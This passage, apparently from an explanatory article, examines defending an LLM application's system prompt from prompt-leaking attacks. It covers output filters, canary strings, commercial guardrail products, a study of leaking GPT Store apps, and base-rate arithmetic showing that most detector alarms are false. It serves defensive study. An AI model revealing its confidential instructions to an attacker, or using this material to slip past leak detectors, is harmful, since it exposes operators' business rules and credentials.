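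The filter creates another place to steal the rule from. An overlap filter, an embedding filter and a judge all need the prompt or something derived from it. If the judge runs on another company's model, that company receives the rule with every check. The shop could store hashes of the five-word runs instead of the words, but someone who stole the hashes and guessed the rest of the sentence could test 20 dollar amounts instantly. Adding a secret key to the hash would prevent this, as long as the thief didn't get the key too. The record of blocked replies also needs protection, since it collects the text that the filter flagged as most sensitive. A canary is safer in this respect, because the filter needs only a meaningless string.

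### Commercial products

Businesses already use DLP products to stop staff from sending out customers' personal and financial data. Microsoft Purview identifies sensitive data largely by type, using recognisable features such as the standard length and check digit of a payment card number. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails and Google's Model Armor also look for personal data, and have a separate screen for attempts to manipulate a model, which is more relevant to system prompts. Amazon's screen stopped every attack in Unit 42's demonstration, but a few attacks on one sample application aren't enough to establish a detection rate.

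A search for personal data won't find a refund rule, because refund rules have no standard form. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* shows how much such a search could miss. The researchers tested 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Coze, and judged that 1,064 leaked their system prompts. About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions not to reveal them. Developers confirmed that some of the leaked text was genuine. For the rest, the researchers relied on the weaker evidence of getting consistent text in at least seven of ten attempts.

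Every leaked prompt revealed how the application worked, but only 2.9% included a developer's personal details and 1.6% included credentials such as API keys. A filter for personal data and passwords would therefore have found something in fewer than one in twenty prompts. It would still be useful because a leaked key can do immediate damage.

The shop could define its own pattern for the refund rule, such as "$80" near the word "photographs". This would catch some paraphrases that the overlap filter misses, though not one that spelled out "eighty dollars" and mentioned "pictures". It would also put the rule in the DLP product's settings, where more staff could read it.

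### Why most alarms are false

Even a fairly accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. If a fraction *r* of messages are attacks, and the detector catches a fraction *c* of them and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of harmless messages, then

share of alarms that are real = *cr* / (*cr* + *f*(1 − *r*))

Wang and colleagues found that known-answer detection caught 26.6% of MASLeak attacks and wrongly flagged 4.7% of harmless messages. If one message in a thousand were an attack, the detector would catch about 27 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 messages and raise 4,695 false alarms. That is about 177 false alarms for each real one, so an engineer who checked them all would soon start to ignore them.

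The same calculation for three other detectors gives:

| Detector | Attacks caught | False-alarm rate | False alarms per 100,000 messages | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer detection | 26.6% | 4.7% | 4,695 | 0.56% |
| LeakGauge | 96.3% | 5% | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Perplexity detection | 27.9% | 0.9% | 899 | 3.0% |
| AdvGuard | 100% | 1.76% | 1,758 | 5.4% |

The perplexity figures come from the first version of Wang and colleagues' paper, and the AdvGuard figures come from one of its three tests on real conversations. The detectors faced different attacks, so the table can't be used to rank them. It does show how much false alarms matter, since perplexity detection catches less than a third as many attacks as LeakGauge, yet a larger share of its alarms are real.

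Published scores can hide this problem, because test sets contain far more attacks than real traffic probably does. AdvGuard's F1 score in that test was 98%, which implies that about three in ten test queries were attacks. If only one message in a thousand were an attack, even a detector that caught every attack would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for half of its alarms to be real.

A second check can reduce false alarms. Suppose the shop sends only LeakGauge's alarms to a judge, which confirms 90% of the real ones and 2% of the false ones. That would leave about 87 real alarms and 100 false ones per 100,000 messages, and most customers would never have to wait for the judge. The result would be worse if both detectors wrongly flagged the same harmless questions, such as an honest customer asking how the shop decides on refunds. A canary rarely raises false alarms because a long random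 string almost never appears by accident, so its alarms, though rare, are nearly always worth investigating.

A filter that raises no alarms may not be protecting anything. Feng and Stiller studied models that would reveal a planted secret in response to at least one of 4,096 possible prompts. They had the responses to all of the prompts, so they could calculate how often a smaller test would miss the leak. A random sample of 256 prompts would have found no leak in about 41% of the leaking cases. The shop should therefore test its filter with replies that it knows contain the rule, in all five forms, as well as waiting to see whether an attack gets through.
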